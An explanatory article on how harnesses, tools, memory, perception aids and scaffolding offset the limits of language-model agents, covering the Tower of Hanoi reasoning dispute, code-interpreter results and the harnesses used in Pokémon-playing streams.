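# External aids for constrained AI agents: tools, memory, perception helpers and scaffolding, and how to reason about them

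## Limits of a language-model agent and the aids that offset them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by choosing actions one at a time and receiving the result of each. The model itself produces only text. Other software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, clicking a button in a browser or pressing a key in a game, and returns the results to the model as input. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, write and edit software. Other agents search the web, operate desktop programs or play games.

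Language-model agents fail for reasons that can have little to do with how well the model reasons. An agent may lose track of what it found an hour ago, misread a screen, or have no way to carry out a correct decision, and small errors build up over a long task. Much of the software people write around models exists to offset these weaknesses, roughly as glasses or a notebook do for a person. An external aid, or prosthetic, is anything outside the model that offsets such a weakness, such as a file of notes, a calculator, a map, or a second model that checks the first one's work. People disagree about how much these aids add and about what success with an aid shows about the model itself.

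This section covers limits of ability, not safety rules or ways around them. The two kinds of constraint can look alike from outside because the task goes undone either way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. When Fable 5.1 declines a task that Mythos 5.1 would do, it does so because of these safeguards, not because it lacks the ability.

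### How an agent runs

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The facts a model can produce without help come from these weights, and Anthropic calls this knowledge parametric memory in a teaching page. The weights do not change while the agent works, so anything specific to the task has to arrive as input.

The software that supplies this input goes by two names. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms for the system that lets a model act as an agent, by processing inputs, handling tool calls and returning results. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, calls "scaffolding" a fuzzy term for code around a model, and leaves out anything that alters the model's internals, such as further training. Some writers draw a finer line, on which the model calls a tool but the scaffold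 calls the model. "Harness" here covers all of it. (An "evaluation harness" is something else again: the software that hands out test tasks and grades the results.)

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and generates more tokens, which either form a final message to the user or request a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. Bolin calls everything from the user's question to that message one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

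Each of these calls is separate and starts from the text it is given, although together they look like one continuous worker. OpenAI's service lets a request refer back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use this option, so every request includes the whole conversation so far.

### One turn, item by item

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent which month in sales.csv had the highest sales. The agent follows the pattern Bolin describes, and the turn takes three calls.

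| Call | What enters the model | What leaves the model | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions; descriptions of the tools; a note on which folders the agent may change; a note naming the current folder; the owner's question | Private reasoning; a request to print the first ten lines of the file | Runs the command |
| 2 | Everything from call 1, in and out; the ten lines | More reasoning; a request to run a short script that adds up sales by month | Runs the script |
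| 3 | Everything from calls 1 and 2, in and out; twelve monthly totals | A message naming November | Shows the message to the owner and waits |

The model received only ten lines of the file and twelve totals. It did not receive yesterday's session, in which the owner mentioned that a customer had cancelled a very large November order. The answer is wrong, and more reasoning in the third call would not have fixed it, because the input did not include the cancellation.

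Real harnesses try to fill this gap. In a walkthrough of what Claude Code loads before the user types anything, Anthropic lists a system prompt of 4,200 tokens, 280 tokens about the machine and 680 tokens of notes that Claude wrote to itself in earlier sessions. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes load at startup, whichever comes first. A remark about November further down the file would have no effect until something fetched it from the disk.

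### Where the limits come from

Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, including the state of the outside world, and let *A*(*h*) be the input the model receives. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of agent design, describes this input as the product of an assembly function, which selects and arranges instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and other material. The model draws its output *y* from a probability distribution *P*(*y* | *A*(*h*)). The weights that define *P* are constant, so history can affect the output only through *A*(*h*). If two histories produce the same input text and images, the model responds to both with the same probabilities.

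The memory limit follows from the fact that the imaginary agent received identical inputs whether or not its history included a cancelled order. Nothing, including the model's own reasoning, carries over from one call to the next unless it is saved and put back into the input. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the Claude service keeps private reasoning in the input during a round of tool calls and removes it once the user starts a new turn. Codex, by contrast, sends earlier reasoning back in encrypted form.

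An agent can't solve the problem by writing everything down, because the context window limits the combined size of the input and the model's reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. That is several long novels, but an agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each step would reach the input limit in about 460 steps. Since each request repeats the whole history, the agent would have sent about 212 million tokens in total by then. Services reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation, which works only if the start of the prompt stays exactly the same. So when the working folder changes, Codex adds a new note at the end and leaves the old one in place, and the model has to infer which one still applies.

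When the window is full, the service can stop generating, or a chat product can drop the oldest messages first, which in a naive version would discard the original request before anything else. The harness can also carry out compaction, which replaces the old history with a shorter summary, and whatever the summary omits is lost to every later call. Accuracy and recall also decline as the input grows, an effect that Anthropic's page calls context rot. Problems can therefore start well before the window fills, and a fact in the window may have no influence on the answer.

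Perception is limited in the same way. The model can't distinguish between two scenes that the harness renders identically, such as a street with a red light and the same street with a green light when the text description leaves out colour. A less severe problem arises when the information is present but in a form that the model reads badly. The best form varies with the task. Browser agents can work from the DOM (the browser's internal description of a page) or from screenshots. Anthropic found extracted text more efficient for summarising a Wikipedia article, and screenshots more efficient for finding a laptop case on Amazon, where the full page description would use many tokens.

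A language model can only propose actions, and the harness has to carry them out. An agent may finish with a message that it has booked a flight, but, as Anthropic points out, the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent without a booking tool cannot create that reservation, even if it outputs the same message.

Guo and colleagues also list faults of the model itself, rather than of the system around it: invented facts, sensitivity to the wording of prompts and a limited ability to verify the results of long tasks. An outside check can catch some of the effects of these faults.

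### Four kinds of aid

Guo and colleagues divide a harness into six components: observation, context, control, action, storage, and a layer for verification and governance. Engineers need a scheme like this to decide where to put a piece of code, but sorting aids by what they do for the agent is better for judging what the agent's success shows. This is partly because the last of the six components combines tests that catch mistakes with permission gates that exist for safety.

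Some aids restore information the agent once had, such as a saved note about the cancelled order, a compaction summary or a searchable record of past actions. The usual comparison is a person with amnesia who keeps a notebook.

Other aids translate a scene into a form the model can read. If the shop's accounts were a photographed ledger, a text-recognition program could turn the page into rows and columns. Ideally, a translation adds nothing that wasn't already visible. Gauges are also translations. For example, some Claude models receive a running count of their remaining tokens after each tool call, which they would otherwise have to estimate.

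An aid can also carry out a step, as the script that added up the monthly totals did. In another survey, *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that language models are often good at proposing the steps of a calculation but unreliable at performing them, which is why handing the arithmetic to a program helps. The model still has to choose the right calculation.

Finally, an aid can tell the agent what to do, through instructions, hints, worked examples or ready-made plans. For the shop, it might be a line in the standing instructions telling the agent to ask about cancelled orders before naming the best month.

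That line would have corrected the answer about November, which raises the question of how much credit the agent would deserve. If someone who has already walked through a maze writes down every turn, any model that can read can follow the list to the exit. The run measures the writer's knowledge of the maze and the agent's ability to follow directions, not its ability to find a way through unfamiliar passages. At the other extreme, "check your work" contains almost no information about any particular task. Most real guidance lies somewhere between. The score is harder to interpret when a designer watches an agent fail at certain tasks, writes advice to suit them, and then reports the score on the same tasks. One remedy is to try the aid on held-out tasks, which the designer had not seen. Another is to give the same advice to a much weaker model. If that model now succeeds too, the success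 was probably due mostly to the advice.

The kind of help an aid gives depends on where its content came from, not on its form. Codex has a tool for updating a task plan. The plan looks like direction, but the model writes it and the harness only hands it back, so it works as memory. A tool called "find route" looks like help with a single step, but if the task was supposed to test route-finding, the tool contains the designer's solution. A map that marks only the doors that matter also contains the designer's solution, though it looks like a translation. Fu and colleagues similarly separate the model's own capabilities, the infrastructure that a system provides in advance, and the code that an agent writes for itself while working. A script the agent wrote itself is much better evidence of its ability than the same script supplied ready-made.

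Guidance is still legitimate. A company that uses an agent to do its accounts will want the instructions to include everything useful its bookkeepers know, and will not care who gets the credit.

### The bare model and the system

The company and the sceptic are asking different questions. One is what the bare model can do with the least harness that lets it attempt the task. The other is what the system can do, meaning the model together with its harness, as people would deploy or test it. Guo and colleagues write an agent as a pair of model and harness, ⟨*M*, *H*⟩, and argue that performance is a property of the pair. Anthropic likewise warns that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together.

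Laboratories' own tables note in brackets whether a model had tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 74.2% "with tools" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 73.4% with "no tools" on a chart-reading test called Chartography. The scores are close, but only the first includes the help of tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, relays figures that show a wider gap within a single test, GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about real-world PDF documents. Fable 5 passed 29.8% under strict marking. The figure was 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. The marking may not have been the same throughout, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the answer to whether Fable 5 can handle difficult PDFs could be "mostly not" for the model alone and "mostly yes" for the model with these aids.

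A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improved a model's reasoning should evaluate the bare model, since a clever harness could hide the difference. Someone judging what an agent might do in the world should evaluate the whole system, including its scaffolding. AISafety.info points out, in discussing safety evaluations, that users will inevitably build scaffolding to make a released model more powerful, so a poor result from the bare model is weak reassurance. A system's success also doesn't show that its model could have managed alone.

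"Bare" is also a matter of degree. A model cannot play a video game unless something sends it the screen and passes on its key presses, and somebody has to decide how. The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. Compaction in Codex began as a command that the user typed; later OpenAI's service took over the summarising, and Codex now triggers it automatically. Guo and colleagues describe developers training planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights, so that the bare model can do work that a harness once did. A bare-model score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester lists what the harness still supplied, including the format of the observations and anything that carried over between calls.

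## Code interpreters and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested models without tools on four puzzles of adjustable size. The models solved small versions and failed completely on larger ones, which the researchers took as evidence of a limit on reasoning. The paper set off a long argument about what such tests measure. Critics answered that the same models could solve the best-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, at any size if they had a code interpreter, a tool that runs a program the model has written and returns the output.

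### The experiment

The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue checkers along a row with one gap. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given order.

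Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long private reasoning before answering. These included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on. They prompted each model for the complete list of moves, and a simulator checked the moves one by one. One illegal move failed the whole attempt. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could produce up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

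Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight disks, and R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. Failures came much sooner in River Crossing. The three-pair version takes 11 moves, and the first mistake came at about the fourth. Near the point of collapse, the models also spent fewer tokens on reasoning, although they had plenty left. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt did not improve results on Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity and may be facing fundamental barriers.

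### How small errors add up

To move *n* disks, a player first moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the smaller ones back on top. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^*n* − 1, so ten disks take 1,023 moves.

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake. The chance of a perfect run of *T* moves is *p*^*T*. The table gives this probability for two values of *p*. Its token counts assume ten tokens per move, an estimate from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply to the Apple paper.

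| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Perfect run at 99.9% per move | Perfect run at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | 44% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 6 in 10^15 | 4% |

If a model is equally reliable on every move, adding a disk roughly squares its chance of success, because the solution needs slightly more than twice as many moves. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at one size would succeed about 64% of the time at the next, then 41%, 17% and 3%. A graph of success rate against number of disks can therefore show a collapse even if the model's reliability per move stays the same.

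Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task a model can complete with a given success rate *s*. Setting *p*^*H* = *s* gives *H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a success rate of one half, *H* is about 69 moves at 99% per-move accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each of these gains in accuracy would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

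The formula assumes a constant error rate, but Sinha and colleagues found that error rates can rise as a task goes on. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then fed them words one at a time and asked for a running total, so the models had nothing to plan. Most models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, models made more mistakes on later words. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show this effect.

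The simple formula only partly fits the Apple results. R1's 18.2% on 255 moves corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move, which is believable. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. A constant error rate doesn't predict that, because the total length of the puzzle shouldn't affect the first 50 moves.

### Output limits, early stopping and impossible puzzles

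Critics noted that the largest puzzles could not fit in the answer. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for at most twelve disks. Lawsen originally assumed that models had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that the models didn't do this, and Lawsen conceded in the corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same point in Apple's defence in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, noting that eight disks need only 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues later removed Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks from their paper.

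A better explanation for part of the collapse is that the models stopped trying to work out the moves by hand. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post, a researcher describes rerunning the Hanoi test. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that the full solution was too long to work out by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list without reasoning about it. This would explain both the shorter reasoning and the early errors on very large puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues did filter out answers that ignored the requested format, but a careless list in the right format would have passed. But giving up doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, so some of the collapse must come from real mistakes in a list the model was trying to get right.

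Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. Models normally choose each token partly at random. Turning this off for R1 did not prevent the collapse, and at eight disks R1 did worse. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but errors could still have accumulated, because a model's most probable next move can also be wrong.

The River Crossing test was more plainly flawed, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Models had therefore scored zero on cases that cannot be solved. The revised Apple paper restricts the analysis to fewer than six pairs and notes that performance mostly collapsed at three, where a solution exists. The objection about River Crossing was correct, even though Lawsen, according to the technology news site The Decoder, had called the reply a joke filled with errors.

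### Writing a program instead

Letting a model write code for the part of a problem that needs exact computation was already a familiar idea. PAL, a method that Gao and colleagues published in 2023, had a model answer mathematical word problems by writing Python for an interpreter to run. The same year, Schick and colleagues trained a model called Toolformer to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text.

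Hanoi suits this approach well because the three-part method for moving *n* disks is almost a program already. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were nearly always right and used under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing every move would take about 328,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is easy to believe because this is a standard exercise for beginning programmers.

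Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested tools on all four Apple puzzles with DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 3 and the reasoning versions of both. Each model made five attempts at each size. These are the results at size nine:

| Puzzle | No tools | Python interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 0/5 for every model | 5/5 for every model |
| Checker Jumping | 0/5 for every model | 0/5 for every model |
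| River Crossing | 0/5 for every model | 4/5 for DeepSeek-R1, 0/5 for the rest |
| Blocks World | 0/5 for every model | 5/5 for both reasoning models, 2/5 for Qwen 3, 1/5 for DeepSeek-V3 |

With the interpreter, each model's score on a given puzzle was the same from size three to size thirteen. This makes sense, because a correct program stays accurate as the puzzle grows. On Blocks World the reasoning models gained far more than the ordinary ones, so the benefit also depended on the model's ability to write the right program.

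Two of these results need care. Song and colleagues write that they kept Apple's boat size, under which River Crossing with nine pairs has no solution, yet R1 scored 4/5. Either the boat was larger or the scoring program accepted invalid answers. The scores of zero on Checker Jumping are oddly low. Song and colleagues treat the puzzle as a hard reasoning problem that tools can't fix, but three checkers on each side allow only 140 arrangements, which a routine search program could go through almost instantly. The models must have misread the rules, returned the answer in the wrong form, or written faulty code, which an interpreter would run without correcting.

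Song and colleagues also had models write code and trace through it themselves, without an interpreter. No model solved Hanoi with nine or more disks this way. A scratchpad that carried notes and partial answers across up to five calls did no better at those sizes, although it helped R1 on Blocks World. So the gain on Hanoi came from having an interpreter execute the program, rather than from thinking in code or having more room to write.

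### The case for testing without tools

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would have defeated the test's purpose. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct program might show little more than recall. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the students understand the method. Marcus uses the same analogy, and adds that solving puzzles with code is a victory for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which he has long advocated.

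The reply is right that printing a Hanoi program is weak evidence of problem-solving, because the method is well known. Failing to write out 255 moves is also weak evidence about problem-solving, because the difficulty lies in carrying out that known method. The researcher who reran the test admits that they would almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves, and that they would write a script too.

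Giving the model the algorithm was meant to settle this. For Hanoi, the result mostly shows that a model which already knows the method gains nothing from being told it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore point to Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where the algorithm didn't help either. But the algorithm they supplied there is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. Following it without running code can take many more steps than the solution has moves, so it may have been little use to a model that makes mistakes over long sequences.

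A stronger reason to measure execution is that many long tasks can't be reduced to a program. Sinha and colleagues note that reasoning is often too fuzzy to implement as a tool, so the model has to carry out some steps itself, and that even calling the right tools in the right order takes reliable execution. An agent sorting a thousand customer complaints can't leave all the judgement to Python, so its error rate per step still matters.

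### Aids that leave the moves to the model

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a tool that keeps track of the puzzle would help models solve Hanoi, as it might if their weakness is exact execution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 chose one move at a time, and the tool blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Performance collapsed at smaller sizes than when the models wrote the whole solution in one go, and they often went in loops. Su and colleagues did not repeat their trials, so the exact sizes mean little, but the tool clearly didn't solve the problem.

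One possible reason appears in an error analysis of OpenAI's o4-mini in *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks. Most of the model's mistakes in Checker Jumping came from updating the board incorrectly after a move, while most of its mistakes in Hanoi came from choosing the wrong move. Displaying the current position would fix the first kind of mistake but not the second. The wrong choices don't necessarily mean that the model lacks a method, though. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used randomly labelled disks to rule out memorised solutions, and found that accuracy fell in the pattern expected from an accumulation of small random errors.

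Random errors are the kind that repetition can remove. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Hanoi with 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake and without asking the model for a program. Their harness made a separate call for each move and gave it only the information needed for that move. It sampled several answers, threw out any with warning signs such as bad formatting, and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability *p* and competes with a single wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

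*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

At 99% accuracy per sample, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The calculation assumes that the samples make independent mistakes. If the model tends to make the same mistake every time, more votes won't correct it.

Su and colleagues also asked for one move at a time, but each of their calls included the full history of moves. Meyerson and colleagues left the history out and added voting. Sinha and colleagues' finding about planted errors suggests that removing the history could matter, although the two Hanoi experiments differ in too many ways, including the models used, to prove it. Dividing the work is not enough on its own. The Decoder describes a replication in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on Hanoi in smaller sub-tasks and still failed at eight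 disks or more.

### Later models

Newer models can do much more without running code, but how much depends heavily on the task. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers from a dictionary a model could add in a single answer while staying right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. This task is easier than a puzzle where each move depends on the one before, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups.

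Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found much shorter limits on a puzzle in which the player rearranges a row of items by swapping neighbours. They tested twelve models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved between 17% and 42% unaided, and between 76% and 94% with a search program. Opus 4.5 went from 34.8% to 93.6%. Unaided accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so they could probably have solved longer puzzles at higher effort.

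The search program in this experiment did more than an interpreter would, because it found the complete solution. The model only had to pass the puzzle in and copy the answer out, and most of the remaining failures were errors in those two steps. The gap of more than 50 points is therefore the most that offloading this kind of work could add. An agent that had to write the search program itself would gain less whenever it got the program wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu report unaided accuracy above 85% on puzzles of ten swaps or fewer, and suggest that calling a tool may not be worth the overhead there.

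## Perception and navigation aids in Pokémon

A model playing a video game usually receives a picture and has to work out from it where the player is standing, what is a wall and what is a door, whereas a model working on the Tower of Hanoi receives the complete, correct position as text. Since February 2025, people have livestreamed language models playing Pokémon, a series of role-playing games, using harnesses that provide very different amounts of help with reading the screen. The early models could hardly cross a room unaided. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that a model had finished one of the games from screenshots alone.

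In Pokémon Red, and in the nearly identical Pokémon Blue, the player walks around a map of square tiles, catches creatures and battles with them. To win, the player must earn eight badges from gym leaders, then defeat the Elite Four and the Champion. This takes an average person about 26 hours. Language models manage the battles fairly well but get lost between them, in mazes such as the Mt. Moon cave and, near the end, Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way.

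### What the harnesses supplied in April 2025

David Hershey of Anthropic began working on a Pokémon harness for Claude as a side project in 2024. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes how, early on, it was a big deal when Claude left the player's house and found Professor Oak, who gives the player their first Pokémon. The public stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, started in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which won three badges but could spend days in a single maze.

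Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, soon started a second stream, Gemini Plays Pokémon, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. By 19 April, Gemini was nearly twice as far into the game as Claude. It had taken about 68,000 actions, compared with about 215,000 for Claude. Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) compared what the two harnesses provided.

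| Aid | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Marked screenshots | Grid coordinates, with walls in red and walkable tiles in cyan | A grid with more detailed text labels |
| Data read from the game's memory | Yes | Yes |
| Text minimap | No | Yes; it fills in as Gemini explores |
| Pathfinder | A tool that walks to any reachable tile on the current screen | A separate copy of Gemini that plans routes by reasoning |
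| Critic model | "Critic Claude" | "Guide Gemini" |
| Saved notes and automatic summaries | Yes | Yes |
| General advice on how to play | Yes | Yes |

The markings and the memory data translate the scene into a form the model can read. The critic, a second copy of the model with its own prompt, looks for common mistakes and suggests ways out. The minimap is harder to classify. On his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang argues that it is justified because people build mental maps as they play and current models can't, which would make it a memory aid. But its blank areas also showed Gemini where to go next. When the stream continued after Gemini had finished the game, Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon, and viewers suspected this was because the fully explored map had no blank areas left to head for.

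### Why Gemini's lead did not show a better model

Both models were bad at reading Pokémon screens, so Gemini's labels and minimap gave it a substantial advantage unrelated to its own ability. Claude's pathfinder was arguably better, although one of Bradshaw's readers disputed this. Claude's tool could only reach tiles on the screen, while Gemini's could plan a route across any area it had already explored.

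Zhang also changed the harness during the run. He added the pathfinder on 14 April, and with it Gemini solved a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout where it had been stuck. The pathfinder is a general tool rather than a hint about one maze, but Zhang could see where Gemini was failing when he chose what to build, so the score is still hard to interpret. He says his only specific hint was that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

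Luck also affected the results. On one visit to the Safari Zone, an important area, Gemini failed because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year of running time, by which point there would be new models to test. Zhang credited his framework for Gemini's lead and asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark.

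Gemini went on to beat the game in May 2025. According to PC Gamer, that run took 813 hours and a second took 406.5. The second run used both a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a more developed harness, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. By then the harness included a separate copy of Gemini with a prompt for solving the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Zhang notes that Gemini could occasionally solve them without this helper, which mainly made it more reliable.

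A good enough harness can handle most of the game. In September 2026, Pokémon Red was beaten by Jev, a model that is not a language model and can only pick from a list of options. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that the harness changelog had 474 entries, most of which described a failure and the change made in response. When Jev got stuck, Claude Opus 5 read the game log and rewrote Jev's options. In a separate project, another developer first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left the starting town. Jev's win is therefore mostly evidence of the abilities of the people and the model that wrote its options.

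### One harness, three models

Comparing models is fairer when they use the same harness. *Research Notes* (2025), by an anonymous developer, describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red with a version of Hershey's basic harness. The developer added aids one after another and noted what changed. These are one person's impressions, without repeated trials or formal scores, but they cover individual aids, which the streams did not isolate.

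The most useful aid was the passability overlay, which colours walls red and walkable tiles cyan. Without it, the models spent much of their time trying to walk through obstacles. Claude and Gemini still sometimes mistook open ground for a building and searched it for a door, even with the overlay. Grid coordinates helped Claude specify its target in the navigation tool, which it had been awful at using because it couldn't tell which tile was which.

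A line of text naming the current location also mattered more than the developer expected. Without this location tag, the models invented a location and acted on it, and one concluded it had teleported four cities away. Even with the tag, they often argued that it must be wrong. They stopped only when the prompt included a stern instruction to trust the tag, with the explanation that it came straight from the game's memory.

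Other aids did less:

- Coloured squares on tiles the model had already visited, meant to push it towards new ground, helped only slightly. Claude used them better in one forest maze after the prompt told it to do a "depth-first search", a programmer's term for following each branch to its end before backing up. It gave up just short of the exit.
- Labels that the model could attach to places, such as a door, brought small gains. A wrong label could distract it for up to hundreds of actions.
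- The critic helped on balance, but now and then it picked up a false belief from the main model and repeated it.

Text maps that the models drew for themselves probably did more harm than good. The maps had inconsistent coordinates and pointed the wrong way. Poor visual perception explains part of this. When Claude stood in tall grass and tried to map its surroundings, it drew almost solid forest. But the models still couldn't produce a usable map when the developer replaced the screenshot with accurate data about which tiles were blocked, so poor spatial reasoning was also part of the problem. Zhang's minimap avoided this problem because software drew it from the game's own data.

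The worst failure came from o3's own mistake. Early in the game the player chooses a Pokémon from three balls on a table. O3 recorded their position a couple of tiles off, then wandered around that corner of the laboratory for hundreds of actions, although the screenshots plainly showed no balls there. Extra instructions didn't fix this kind of error. O3 was better than the other two at using its context window, which made things worse here because the wrong coordinates stayed in it. Claude 3.7 was more likely to notice that an earlier statement was nonsense and drop it. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect when they planted wrong totals in a model's history. An aid that preserves information therefore needs some way to correct the mistakes it preserves.

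The developer was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude on the same harness. Gemini got further on the streams, but that might have depended on whether it could recognise one tree that the player has to cut down. Even the shared harness needed adjusting for each model. Gemini seemed to take in the screenshot consistently only when the game data came before it as a single block of text, and o3 often overlooked data that arrived only as the result of a tool call.

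*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of language-model agents on video games, offers some evidence in Gemini's favour. On its Pokémon Red test, which supplied the game state as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, DeepSeek-R1 75.0, Claude 3.7 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9, averaged over three trials. Adding screenshots left Gemini's score unchanged and raised GPT-4o's only to 41.7, a difference well within the noise. Gemini may therefore have been the better player, and for reasons other than vision, although this could not be determined from the streams.

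### Taking the aids away

After people criticized his elaborate harness, Zhang had Gemini play again with less and less help. By about March 2026, Gemini had beaten Pokémon Blue without the minimap, the prepared pathfinding and boulder-puzzle helpers, or ready-made data on which tiles were walkable. It could still write its own Python scripts to find routes. The remaining harness was roughly comparable to Claude's.

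Over the year, Hershey removed the critic, some hints about the visuals and much of the general advice from Claude's harness. But he also added markings that made spinning floor tiles look like obstacles, and made one maze easier by waiting for the character to stop spinning before taking the screenshot. Several new Claude models failed to get past the point that Claude 3.7 had reached. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, got past it and went on to win all eight badges.

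Opus 4.5's progress was extremely uneven. It spent about 50,000 steps (rounds of looking, reasoning and acting) in the Silph Co. building, where it needed a key card that was lying on the floor. It had come to treat items on the ground as worthless, and when it did notice the card, it often mistook it for an unimportant character, even though the harness put a small text label on such objects. It then got stuck in Victory Road because it couldn't see the floor switches and had to push boulders around blindly.

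Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. People who followed the stream disagree about why. One says that it couldn't see the switches either, and solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Another recalls that Opus 4.6 noticed the odd-looking tile and suggested once or twice that it might be a switch, but usually dismissed it as an item or a floor decoration. According to this viewer, Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like, did better on later puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

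If that recollection is right, the image was clear enough, but Opus 4.6 didn't know that this tile was the one to aim for. A person would have worked this out by elimination, since it was the only walkable tile that looked different. An oracle test, in which the tester supplies a perfect version of the missing ability, could check this explanation. The harness would print the coordinates of every unusual tile without saying what any of them did. If Opus 4.6 then solved the puzzles, its problem was seeing the tiles. If it solved them only when the text called the tile a switch, its problem was working out what the tile was for.

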